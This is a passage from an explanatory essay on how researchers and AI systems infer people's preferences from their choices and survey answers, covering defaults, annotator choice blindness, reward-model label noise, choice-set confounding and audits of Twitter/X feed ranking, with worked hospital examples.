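Only the last difference was statistically significant, but it could matter in practice. The forced answers would suggest that a general schedule was worth €30 more than a flexible one, while the answers given with an opt-out would suggest it wasn't. Two weaker preferences also depended on whether patients could opt out. Their preference for an elaborate exercise schedule was significant only when they could, and their preference for coaching groups of five only when they couldn't.

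Veldwijk and colleagues also conclude that the opt-out violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, because in 13 of the 18 tasks it drew noticeably more people from one programme than from the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the logit rule both programmes lose the same proportion of their people, so one with 70% of the picks should lose more than one with 30%. The loss can also be uneven because patients differ, for example if those who dislike paying for any programme chose the cheaper one when they had to choose.

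Opting out also doesn't always mean that a patient dislikes both programmes. Less educated patients opted out more often, as did those who got the opt-out tasks first. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that some people opted out because the questions were hard, and that practice on the forced tasks made the questions easier. Patients who had already picked a programme in a forced task may also have wanted to stick to their answer when the task was repeated. Whatever the reason, the learner treats "none" as a judgment that neither programme was good enough.

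They recommend a dual-response design, which asks two questions about each pair. The patient says which programme she prefers, and then whether she would join it. Her first answer shows how she trades off the programmes' attributes, even if she would decline both, and her second helps the hospital estimate how many people will join.

*Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 477 donors. Each donor compared six pairs of incentive schemes, and could then only keep or reject the scheme they had just picked. The estimates from the forced and unforced answers did not differ significantly. But all the donors had given blood in the past year, and the researchers recruited them at donation sites, so very few wanted to opt out and the two sets of answers were almost the same.

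### Boxes that are already ticked

A deployer can influence choices without adding or removing options by making one of them the default. In a randomised study published in 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three advance directives. One form had care aimed at comfort already ticked, another had care aimed at extending life ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Patients could change any answer. When comfort was already ticked, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked.

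If ticking an option in advance never makes anyone less likely to choose it, these figures imply that about 43% of patients would choose comfort under either default, 23% would choose something else under either, and the remaining 34% would choose whichever option was ticked. Halpern and colleagues concluded that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. That may be true of the 34%, but the other two-thirds gave answers that didn't depend on the default.

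*Structuring healthcare advance directives* also found that defaults affected choices, in a similar experiment with Chinese patients who had advanced cancer. When life extension was the default, 66% of patients kept it, while 37.2% chose it on a form without a default. For comfort care, the figures were 32.6% and 16.3%. The size of the effect is uncertain because 58.1% chose life extension on a second form without a default. Compared with that form, the default added only eight percentage points instead of 29.

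Neither experiment can show why people leave a tick in place. Some may not read the form carefully, some may take the tick as a doctor's recommendation, and some may find the question too painful to think about. The completed form looks the same whether a patient made a kind of decision by trusting the recommendation or made no decision because they skipped the page.

### Annotators who defend the wrong answer

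*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences that developers use to train language models. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of answers. After some of the picks, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the annotator to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead and presented it as their choice.

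Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces. In Wu's experiment, people pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one case, an annotator had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the annotator praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

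The 91% of swaps that went unreported probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification said the answer shown was the wrong one, and nobody asked the annotators directly. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications drew on the answer the person had chosen. The annotators also didn't see the answers side by side after choosing, so they had to notice the swap from memory.

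A developer's software records the pick before any such page appears and doesn't swap it, so the 91% isn't an error rate for training data. The experiment does suggest that many annotators could have accepted either answer. Their picks matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, and coin flips would have matched about half. Many of the pairs may have been close to a tie, but the software stores a near-tie and a firm preference as the same label.

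Wu also studied labels that really are wrong, by reversing some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing about 16% of them at random halved the average gap between a small model's scores for better and worse answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Developers could easily miss this because they usually check how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, and that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than reversing the 30% with scores furthest apart, which is worrying because annotators are probably least sure about close pairs.

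### Changing people to fit the formula

A developer can try to get people to choose the way a formula assumes they do, instead of looking for a formula that fits their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught all the participants this scoring, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips.

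People can judge a clip by the points the vehicle earns in it (partial return) or by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible play (regret). A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination may earn more points during the clip than one that heads straight there but hasn't arrived. The learner has to assume that people use one of these standards, and if it assumes the wrong one, it will infer the wrong point values from their choices.

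When the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's picks moved clearly towards that standard. Each version had about 40 participants. A real developer couldn't display either number, because calculating it requires already knowing the person's values. The researchers therefore also taught people to use one of the standards, with ten participants in each group. The training worked for both standards in the delivery game. When people trained on that game judged clips from a different one, the training worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

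The simplest method was to change the question. One group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved picks slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers repeated the decision-making question and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither significantly moved picks in the intended direction, and the new question moved them towards regret, which it wasn't meant to promote. The tests compared individual judgments, and each group had only nine or ten people who each made dozens of them, so even the significant results should be treated with some caution.

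Closer agreement with the formula didn't always give a better estimate of values. People trained to judge by partial return did so more consistently than untrained people, but a learner that assumed partial return did worse with the trained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the points poorly identified.

The researchers say that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is plausible in a game where the researchers assigned the points, but it would be much harder to establish with patients, who bring their own values. If the hospital trained patients to compare treatments by months and burden, their answers would fit its formula better, partly because they had stopped mentioning other things they care about, such as their grandchildren.

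### When the estimate changes as well as the pick

The logit rule with β = 1 converts the shares into utility gaps, so that the sizes of these effects can be compared. A positive gap means that a learner would infer a preference for the option named first. For the painkillers, the calculation assumes that doctors who prescribed either of the two drugs were split evenly between them.

| Change to the menu | Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
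|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, televisions with ratings | B over A | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Decoy, gambles shown as wheels | $33 over $12 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| More expensive camera | $240 over $170 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second painkiller | A drug over no drug | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Tick moved from life extension to comfort | Comfort over life extension | −0.3 | 1.2 |

Except for the wheels, these changes shift the gap by 1 to 1.5, as much as the difference between treatments A and B in the hospital's log. In three rows the inferred preference reverses. The effect of defaults is the most worrying for a hospital, because it appeared among seriously ill patients filling out a form about their own care. The decoy effect is fairly reliable when every attribute is given as a number and mostly disappears otherwise. Experiments on the compromise effect also tend to describe products in print, so its size in a shop or a clinic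 is less certain.

A change in picks does the least harm when it is random. Suppose 10% of the hospital's records accidentally reverse the patient's choice. The recorded share picking A falls from 73% to 68%, and the estimated gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to about 0.8. Other gaps shrink too, so the learner underestimates how strong patients' preferences are but still ranks the treatments correctly.

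Decoys and defaults shift choices in a particular direction, and a learner that doesn't account for them will fit the shift by changing its weights. If adding an outdated version of A leads more patients to pick A, the learner will raise its weight on months and lower its weight on burden. With those weights, it will underestimate how many patients would want monitoring, which was not on the menu. The opt-out in the diabetes survey had a milder effect because it mainly changed how many people chose a programme at all and left most of the trade-offs between attributes intact.

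The learner can sometimes separate a push from a preference if the deployer varies the menu. Suppose that in Halpern's study a tick adds the same amount t to the utility of whichever option has it, and that g is the gap between comfort and life extension without a tick. The two forms with defaults then give

g + t = 1.21

g − t = −0.28.

The solution is g = 0.465 and t = 0.745. Under the logit rule, a gap of 0.465 with no tick means that 61% choose comfort, the same share that chose it on the form without a default. The match is this close partly by luck, since each form had only about 44 patients. If the hospital had always ticked comfort, the learner would again have had one equation for two unknowns.

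Even then, g describes what patients choose when nothing is ticked in advance, and nobody has shown that this is what they value. In the delivery game, the researchers could check their estimates against the points they had assigned, but a hospital has nothing like this to check against. It could give each patient the form again with the tick in the other place, and have a doctor talk to those who change their answer before the learner treats either answer as evidence of what they want.

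## Comparing what people say with what they choose

A hospital that can't check its estimates against patients' true values can still compare what patients say they want with what they choose. These two kinds of evidence often differ, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

### The case for choices and the case for statements

Many economists trust people's choices more than their statements because choices have consequences. People can also choose without being able to explain what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which she forgot to rule out. It might have learned from her past bookings that she pays more for shorter journeys.

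Those who favor asking people what they want reply that people can only choose from what is available. Braun, Dietz-Terjung and colleagues (2024), in *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders*, point out that regulators and insurers decide which tests and treatments patients can get, so researchers can't observe choices of anything else. If the hospital is considering home care that nobody in the district has had, it has no records of patients choosing it, but it can still ask patients whether they would want it.

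People can also say that they dislike one of their own habits. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example that applies to a patient with exercises to do after an operation. Suppose the effort of a session lowers her utility by 4 units, the benefit the next day raises it by 6, and she gives only half weight to anything that isn't immediate. A week ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she values the session at 3 − 2 = 1 and plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so the session is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she skips it. Someone reading the hospital's log would conclude that she doesn't want to exercise, but if asked, she may well say that she does and is annoyed with herself.

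Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not a reliable guide in such cases, because her plans and her actions reveal opposite preferences. Her statement isn't conclusive either, since good intentions are easy to form a week ahead and she may be telling the physiotherapist what he wants to hear.

### How statements go wrong

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. According to Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in research, it is particularly common in health care because surveys often cover treatments that respondents have never had and may never need.

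Some people answer strategically, for example by understating how much they would pay for a public service (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018, *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*). Others want to make a good impression. *Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments* compares grocery shoppers' stated and actual choices and finds evidence of this in their answers to direct questions about themselves. Indirect questions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

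People may also answer honestly but be wrong about how they will feel. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of pain relief in childbirth at a hospital in Singapore. Models based on women's survey answers underestimated how many would choose an epidural. This is what one would expect if people, while calm, underestimate how much pain or fear will affect their decisions.

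Hypothetical bias can be large when researchers ask people to name a price. Quaife and colleagues cite three meta-analyses of such studies, mostly about transport, with median biases ranging from 25% to 300%. Those figures may not apply to discrete choice experiments. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues say in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that researchers understand the bias much less well in that setting.

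Vague wording can mislead a learner even when everyone answers sincerely. Braun and colleagues asked patients at two German sleep centres to choose between sleep tests they could do at home, and analysed 288 completed surveys. The tests differed in seven attributes, and diagnostic accuracy was the only one without a statistically significant effect on patients' choices. Patients probably do care whether a test gives the right diagnosis. But the survey described accuracy as "very good", "good" or "acceptable", and Braun and colleagues suggest that patients saw no reason to pay or wait for more than an acceptable level. If the survey had given the number of cases each test missed, accuracy might have had a large effect.

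### How choices go wrong

Real choices can rest on mistakes. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which American workers, on average, rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into those shares may care as much about safety as anyone, but a learner that assumes she understands the risk will infer that she likes taking risks.

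Choices can also reflect inattention. At four companies where new employees had to ask to join the retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the same companies enrolled people automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. As with the ticked boxes on advance directives, many employees had probably just left things as they were, but a learner could infer from either set of records that they had strong views about saving.

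Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's real interests: she accepted a default, the decision was complex, she had little experience of it, someone was marketing an option to her, or the costs and benefits came at different times. Choosing a cancer treatment often involves most of these. The patient has usually never made the decision before, her surgeon has recommended one treatment, and she will feel some of the effects only years later. Hardly any of the signs apply when she buys a sandwich in the hospital café, so that choice is better evidence of her tastes than her choice of treatment is of her values.

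A lack of alternatives causes a different kind of error. If a patient has to choose between two treatments and wants neither, even a careful, well-informed choice won't reveal that.

### Parents' answers and their children's vaccinations

To find out how well survey answers predict behaviour, researchers need to follow the same people from the survey to the real decision. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (2015), Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues did this in the Netherlands, just before the national programme began offering every baby a hepatitis B vaccine. They sent 2,000 parents of newborns a discrete choice experiment with four pairs of situations, which varied in things such as whether the parents knew the risk of side effects, who had told them the vaccine was safe and whether their friends were vaccinating. Parents picked a situation from each pair, then rated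 how certain they were that they would vaccinate in it. The researchers counted ratings below 6 out of 10 as refusals.

Four weeks later, the researchers offered the vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study. They used each parent's answers to predict the parent's decision, and checked 247 of these predictions against vaccination records.

| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
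| Predicted to vaccinate | 191 | 33 |
| Predicted not to vaccinate | 17 | 6 |

The predictions were right for 197 parents (80%). But 208 parents (84%) vaccinated, so predicting that every parent would accept, without using the survey, would have been slightly more accurate. Of the parents predicted to accept, 85% did, as did 74% of those predicted to refuse.

The offer differed slightly from the choice in the survey because an ethics board required the researchers to tell parents that insurance covered any harm from the study. This may have alarmed some who had meant to accept. Others may have read about the vaccine because of the survey and changed their minds. The 247 parents were better educated than those who didn't take part in the follow-up, and more favourable to vaccination than the full sample, so the survey might perform differently among parents with more varied views.

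### Why refusals are harder to predict

Researchers describe such results with two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the percentage of correct survey predictions among people who accepted an offer, and specificity is the same percentage among people who declined. For the Dutch parents, sensitivity was 191 out of 208, or 92%, and specificity was 6 out of 39, or 15%.

Quaife and colleagues pooled six studies, including the Dutch one, and found a similar imbalance, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%. The studies covered 844 choices, such as whether to have a chlamydia test or join a lifestyle programme for diabetes. By their counts, the surveys predicted 636 of these choices correctly, while predicting that everyone would accept would have been correct for 638.

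The imbalance comes partly from how often surveys predict acceptance. Lambooij and colleagues predicted it for 91% of parents. Picking that 91% at random would have given an expected sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 9%, close to the actual figures. Across the six studies, the surveys predicted acceptance in 83% of cases, so random picks would have given about 83% and 17%. The pooled results are better than that, so the answers contained some information about who would refuse, though not much.

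Saying yes in a survey is also easier than following through. In a study of health checks at pharmacies, the survey predicted that 88 of 128 people would have the check, but only 34 did. Most people declined, so a shortage of refusals doesn't explain the poor predictions. A real offer can also persuade people who said no. In the chlamydia study, women completed the questionnaire and then saw a doctor who offered them the test. The survey predicted that 21 of the 111 would decline, but 19 of those 21 accepted, perhaps because it is harder to refuse a doctor than to decline on a questionnaire.

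Zhang and colleagues updated the review with studies published up to July 2024. Their pooled sensitivity was 89%, almost the same as before, but specificity rose to 52%. That increase depends partly on three studies from one research team. Without them, specificity was 39%, and at least one of the three had compared its predictions with another hypothetical question instead of real behaviour. The two reviews also use different counts for some of the same studies.

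The accuracy of predictions for whole populations varied just as much. In rural Tanzania, a survey predicted that 57% of women would give birth at home, and 61% did. Among Dutch patients with breast cancer, a survey predicted that 58.5% would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did, and most chose a hospital near home. The patients may have valued quality less than they said. They may also not have known which hospital was better, or they may have gone wherever their doctor sent them.

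A hospital designing a new service needs to know both how many people will accept it and what trade-offs they would make. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether the trade-offs people made in surveys matched the ones they made in real life.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

People who use AI agents can either describe what they want or let the agent learn from their past choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in a study of 267 adults in the United States. Subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, all with cash prizes. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

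For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the subject's first 13 choices and the other the written prompt, then had both predict the new choices. A random draw determined whether a subject's bonus depended on their own later choices or on an agent's, so subjects had a reason to take every part seriously.

| Information given to the agent | Later choices matched |
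|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Subject's written prompt | 71% |
| Prompt written by AI from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

In the easy pairs, one option was clearly better, so almost everyone chose it and the agent learned little about individuals. With just two choices from the harder pairs, the agent did as well as it did with the prompt. It used the choices about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which matched 75% when fitted to the same 13 choices. The gap of three percentage points between choices and prompts was statistically significant but small, less than half a question per person. For 28% of subjects, the prompt did better than the choices.

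Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of writing a good prompt. Subjects wrote 239 characters on average. Prompts the AI wrote from their choices averaged 1,546 characters and did about as well as the choices themselves. A written description can contain the necessary information, but most people didn't provide it.

Learning from choices had the largest advantage among people whose preferences are hard to put into a rule. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same prize in both pairs. Ellis and Huang gave each subject four opportunities to show patterns like this. Both agents were less accurate for subjects who showed more of them,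 but the agent with the prompt lost more accuracy. The two agents were about equally accurate for subjects who showed none.

Subjects also chose which agent should act for them. Of those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. A deployer that lets users choose between describing their wishes and sharing their history can't assume they will know which works better for them.

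The results were similar when Ellis and Huang used GPT-5.4. But when the models had both the choices and the prompt, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. The developer's choice of model can therefore affect whether a user's words or her past choices take priority, perhaps without anyone having decided which should.

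The experiment favoured choices, because the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. Ellis and Huang made two of the 13 new pairs by multiplying an earlier pair's prizes by ten, and five others by changing an earlier pair slightly. The remaining six repeated the same kinds of gamble with new probabilities. The results therefore show that choices can predict more choices from similar menus, but not that they would help an agent with options that differ in some new way, where statements should have their greatest advantage. For example, an agent would learn nothing about a patient's views on care at home from 13 choices between hospital treatments, but the patient could state them in one sentence.

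Ellis and Huang also scored both agents by what subjects chose later, so a prompt counted as wrong whenever a subject didn't follow it. This is reasonable for small lotteries, but for the patient who skips her exercises, it would reward the agent that predicted she would skip them and penalise the one that relied on what she said. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research.

### When statements and choices agree

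Agreement between what people say and what they choose can be misleading, because some of it arises by chance. Predictions for the Dutch parents matched their decisions 80% of the time. But because most of the parents seemed willing to vaccinate and most did, about 78% would have matched even if the predictions and decisions had been unrelated.

The same problem can also distort both what people say and what they choose, in which case a second source adds little. A worker who believes that her employer's shares are safe will probably say that she wants them and then buy them. If a survey and a clinic both offer only treatments A and B, a patient can choose A both times without anyone learning that she wanted to be at home. And if she has stopped wanting home care because nobody could get it, she may say she doesn't want it and also choose the ward.

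Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. Suppose a patient tells a researcher with no connection to the hospital that she dreads long treatment, and later turns down her surgeon's recommended treatment because it would take months. She had little reason to please the researcher and some reason to please the surgeon, so politeness doesn't easily explain both what she said and what she chose.

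### Estimating from both sources

Economists can also combine survey answers and real choices in a single model, a method called joint estimation. They usually assume that people make the same trade-offs in surveys as in life but may choose more consistently in one than in the other. They can then use the survey to estimate trade-offs that never came up in real choices, and use the real choices to correct the scale of the estimates.

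Suppose a new survey at the hospital gives a weight of 0.75 to a month gained, 0.25 to each point of burden avoided and 1.5 to care at home. With A's two extra months and four extra points of burden, its utility is 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 higher than B's, so the logit choice rule predicts that 62% of patients will pick A. In the hospital's log, 73% picked it, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If s is the factor that converts survey weights into weights for real choices, then

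0.5s = 1.

So s is 2, and the converted weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 3. With more records, software would estimate s and the weights together by maximum likelihood.

Monitoring gains 2.5 months with no treatment burden and takes place at home. If the hospital offers all three options, the converted weights predict that 87% of patients will choose monitoring, while the original survey weights predict 66%.

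But patients may have picked A more often in the clinic because their surgeons recommended it. If a recommendation adds k to A's utility, the equation becomes 0.5s + k = 1. Setting s = 1 and k = 0.5 fits the log just as well, but predicts that only 58% would choose monitoring. Analysts can't tell these explanations apart using choices from only one menu. If the log included choices from several menus, they could estimate both s and k and test whether people made the same trade-offs in the clinic as in the survey.

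Nobody in the log of hospital treatments chose between home and hospital, so the weight for home care would come entirely from the survey, however long the log was. If patients overstated in the survey how much they wanted to be at home, predictions based on joint estimation would overstate it too.

Joint estimation also assumes that statements and choices measure the same preferences, which isn't true of the patient who regrets skipping her exercises. For such cases, Beshears and colleagues discuss structural estimation. The analyst builds a model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes and impulses as well as their preferences, estimates all three from data, and then states which of them should count towards a person's welfare. By comparing enough of the patient's plans with her actions, an analyst could estimate that she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. If the analyst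 decides that this half weighting shouldn't count, a session is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her and the hospital should help her do it.

This makes the value judgment explicit, but the data can't justify it. Another analyst could use the same estimates, decide that the patient's reluctance on the day deserves respect, and advise the hospital to leave her alone. Beshears and colleagues also warn that the results may be unreliable if the model of behaviour is wrong. The hospital could at least ask her whether she wants reminders, and ask again on a day when she has exercises to do.

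## Choices recorded in deployed systems

Few surveys or experiments reach more than several thousand people, while shops, booking sites and social networks record millions of real choices every day. These records are cheap to collect, and the people making the choices weren't trying to please a researcher. But the system's operator decides what each person can choose from, often based on that person's earlier choices.

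Social networks show each user very few of the available posts. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on Twitter (now called X), and each user reads only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them. If someone never clicks on posts about gardening, she may find gardening dull, or the platform may never have shown her any.

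The hospital's tool could do the same. Suppose it finds that patients who once chose an intensive treatment often do so again, and it stops showing them monitoring. Each time they choose an intensive treatment, the tool estimates a higher probability that they want one, and nobody finds out how many would have chosen monitoring. An experiment would show how many by offering a similar group a different menu, but the log doesn't provide that comparison because the patients who saw monitoring differ from those who didn't.

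### How tailored menus mislead a learner

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gave the resulting error its name. "Choice set" is the economists' term for a menu, and a confounder is a hidden factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Here, people's preferences influence both the menu they get and the option they pick, so a learner may mistake an existing difference in people's preferences for an effect of the menu.

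In their pet example, cat people choose a cat three times out of four and a dog otherwise, dog people do the reverse, and nobody ever chooses a fish. Suppose there are 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people. Three-quarters of the cat people see a menu of only a cat and a dog, and three-quarters of the dog people see one that also includes a fish.

| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | People who pick a dog | Share |
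|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 | 70% |

Including a fish on the menu makes no difference to anyone's choice. If all 1,600 people had seen the same menu, 62.5% would have picked a dog, with or without a fish on it. But a learner that sees only menus and picks would conclude that a fish makes dogs more attractive. Under the logit choice rule with β = 1, it would infer that a dog is worth 0.8 more than a cat from the menu with a fish, and the same as a cat from the menu without one. The correct share of 62.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.5.

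The pattern looks just like the decoy effect in the television experiment, but here nobody assigned the menus at random.

The shares would have been right if cat people and dog people had been equally likely to see each menu, or if everyone had the same tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when menus depend on the person, a population in which everyone follows the logit rule can produce any pattern of choices. A learner with no information about the choosers therefore can't tell real menu dependence from confounding, however many records it has.

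Developers may not notice the problem because they usually test a model on records held back from training, which come from the same tailored menus. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices at a time and varied how closely the menus matched each person's tastes. As the match became closer, standard models got better at predicting the held-back choices but worse at predicting choices from random menus.

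### Commuters in San Francisco

Two well-known surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops seem to contain this error. In both, a larger share of people choose some ways of travelling from a longer menu than from a shorter one, which can't happen if everyone follows the logit rule and menus are unrelated to tastes. Researchers have often used these surveys to show that people's choices depend on the menu, and to test models of such effects.

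The people who prepared the data set the menus. They counted walking as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the respondent had a licence and the household had a car. But people who like walking may choose to live near work, and people who hate driving may never buy a car, so the menus partly reflect the preferences that researchers wanted to estimate.

Tomlinson and colleagues compared models with and without menu effects. When the models ignored travellers' traits, adding menu effects produced a highly significant improvement in fit. When the models included those traits, the improvement was much smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.08 for work trips and 0.36 for shopping). Most of the apparent menu effects therefore probably came from differences between travellers, although the p-value for work trips is low enough that some menu effects there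 may be real.

### Two corrections

One way to correct the estimates is to give more weight to people who saw a menu that was unusual for someone like them. The weight is

1 / (number of menus × probability that such a person sees this menu).

A cat person had a 75% chance of seeing the short menu, so each one who saw it gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.75), or two-thirds. A dog person had a 25% chance, so each one who saw it gets a weight of 2. On the short menu, the 300 cat people count as 200 and the 300 dog people as 600. A quarter of the 200 and three-quarters of the 600 picked a dog, which makes 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. On the long menu, the 100 cat people also count as 200 and the 900 dog people as 600, so the share is again 62.5% and the weighted data show no effect from the fish.

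For this to work, the learner must know every trait that links people to their menus. That is plausible when software picked the menu, because the deployer can look up what information the software used. It is much less plausible when people assemble their own menus by clicking around a shop. The learner must also estimate the probabilities well, which is difficult when there are thousands of possible menus.

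Every kind of person must also have some chance of seeing every menu. If the hospital's tool never offers monitoring to patients over 70, the formula divides by zero, and we can't learn what those patients want by reweighting younger patients' choices. The hospital could avoid this by offering monitoring to a small random share of patients over 70, if it is medically suitable for them and the clinic has room.

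The other correction puts people's traits into the utility formula, so the learner estimates separate utilities for cat people and dog people. The estimates then show that 75% of dog people and 25% of cat people pick a dog on either menu. Weighting recovers only the population average, while this correction also predicts what each kind of person will choose. But the traits must now account for all the differences in what people want. A hospital may know exactly which facts about a patient its software used to build her menu, yet know very little about why she fears a long treatment.

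A learner can use both corrections at once and benefit from whichever correction's assumptions hold. Using both makes the estimates less stable, so Tomlinson and colleagues suggest using only one if the analyst is confident in its assumptions.

They tried both methods on hotel bookings from Expedia. The records included facts about each search, such as the number of adults and children travelling, which probably influenced the hotels listed but are weak evidence of taste. Adding these facts to the utility formula left strong menu effects in place. Weighting changed the results more, greatly reducing the estimated dislike of high prices and weakening the menu effects related to price.

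Tomlinson and colleagues' explanation is that Expedia shows people hotels that already suit them. Someone who wants four stars near the beach gets a page of such hotels and books the cheapest, so in the log she seems to care mostly about price. If the page showed random hotels, she would pay more to avoid a bad location. The explanation makes sense, but they had no bookings from random pages to check it against.

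When a learner has no information about the choosers, their menus can provide some. If a site offers one person two romantic films and another person two dramas, we can reasonably guess that the first would choose the romance if offered one of each. Tomlinson and colleagues applied this idea to an online shop, treating the products a customer viewed as her menu. They grouped customers by what they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. This described purchases much better than a mixed logit model, which had to infer the groups from purchases alone. The method works only for people already in the records, and it assumes that their menus reflect their tastes. It would therefore infer that the hospital's patients like A and B just because the hospital showed them those options.

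### What Twitter's ranking chose

All these corrections try to infer from a log what people would have chosen from other menus. Later audits of social media instead collected posts from a second menu and asked users about both.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

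Users rated the posts from Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its selection of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking favoured posts that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and posts hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Users also said its selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

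In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with posts in date order. A learner that counts time as approval would infer that people like the ranking, including the political posts it selects. The gap between people's behaviour and their stated preferences is modest, though, and the audit found it only for political posts. The comparison may also miss some of the ranking's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and those accounts' posts then appear in the date-ordered feed.

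Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on what users said, by taking the ten posts each user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed users' stated wishes might therefore show them even less of what their opponents think. But each user had only about twenty posts, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite posts from opponents to approve.

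Some economists would object that the survey answers are misleading, because people may claim to dislike angry posts in order to look reasonable. But people who only wanted to look reasonable would presumably have rejected hostility towards their opponents too, and these users did not. Participants may also have tired, since each answered a series of questions about some twenty posts. They were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats.

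### When a reply counts as approval

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of the problem is what the platform counts as a choice. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model trained on human labels identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then measured which posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach the main feed.

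The values of the accounts people followed matched their own stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 between the two rankings. The values that the feed promoted had a slight negative correlation with people's stated values, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a small positive one for Republicans, so the correlation for Republicans is probably close to zero.

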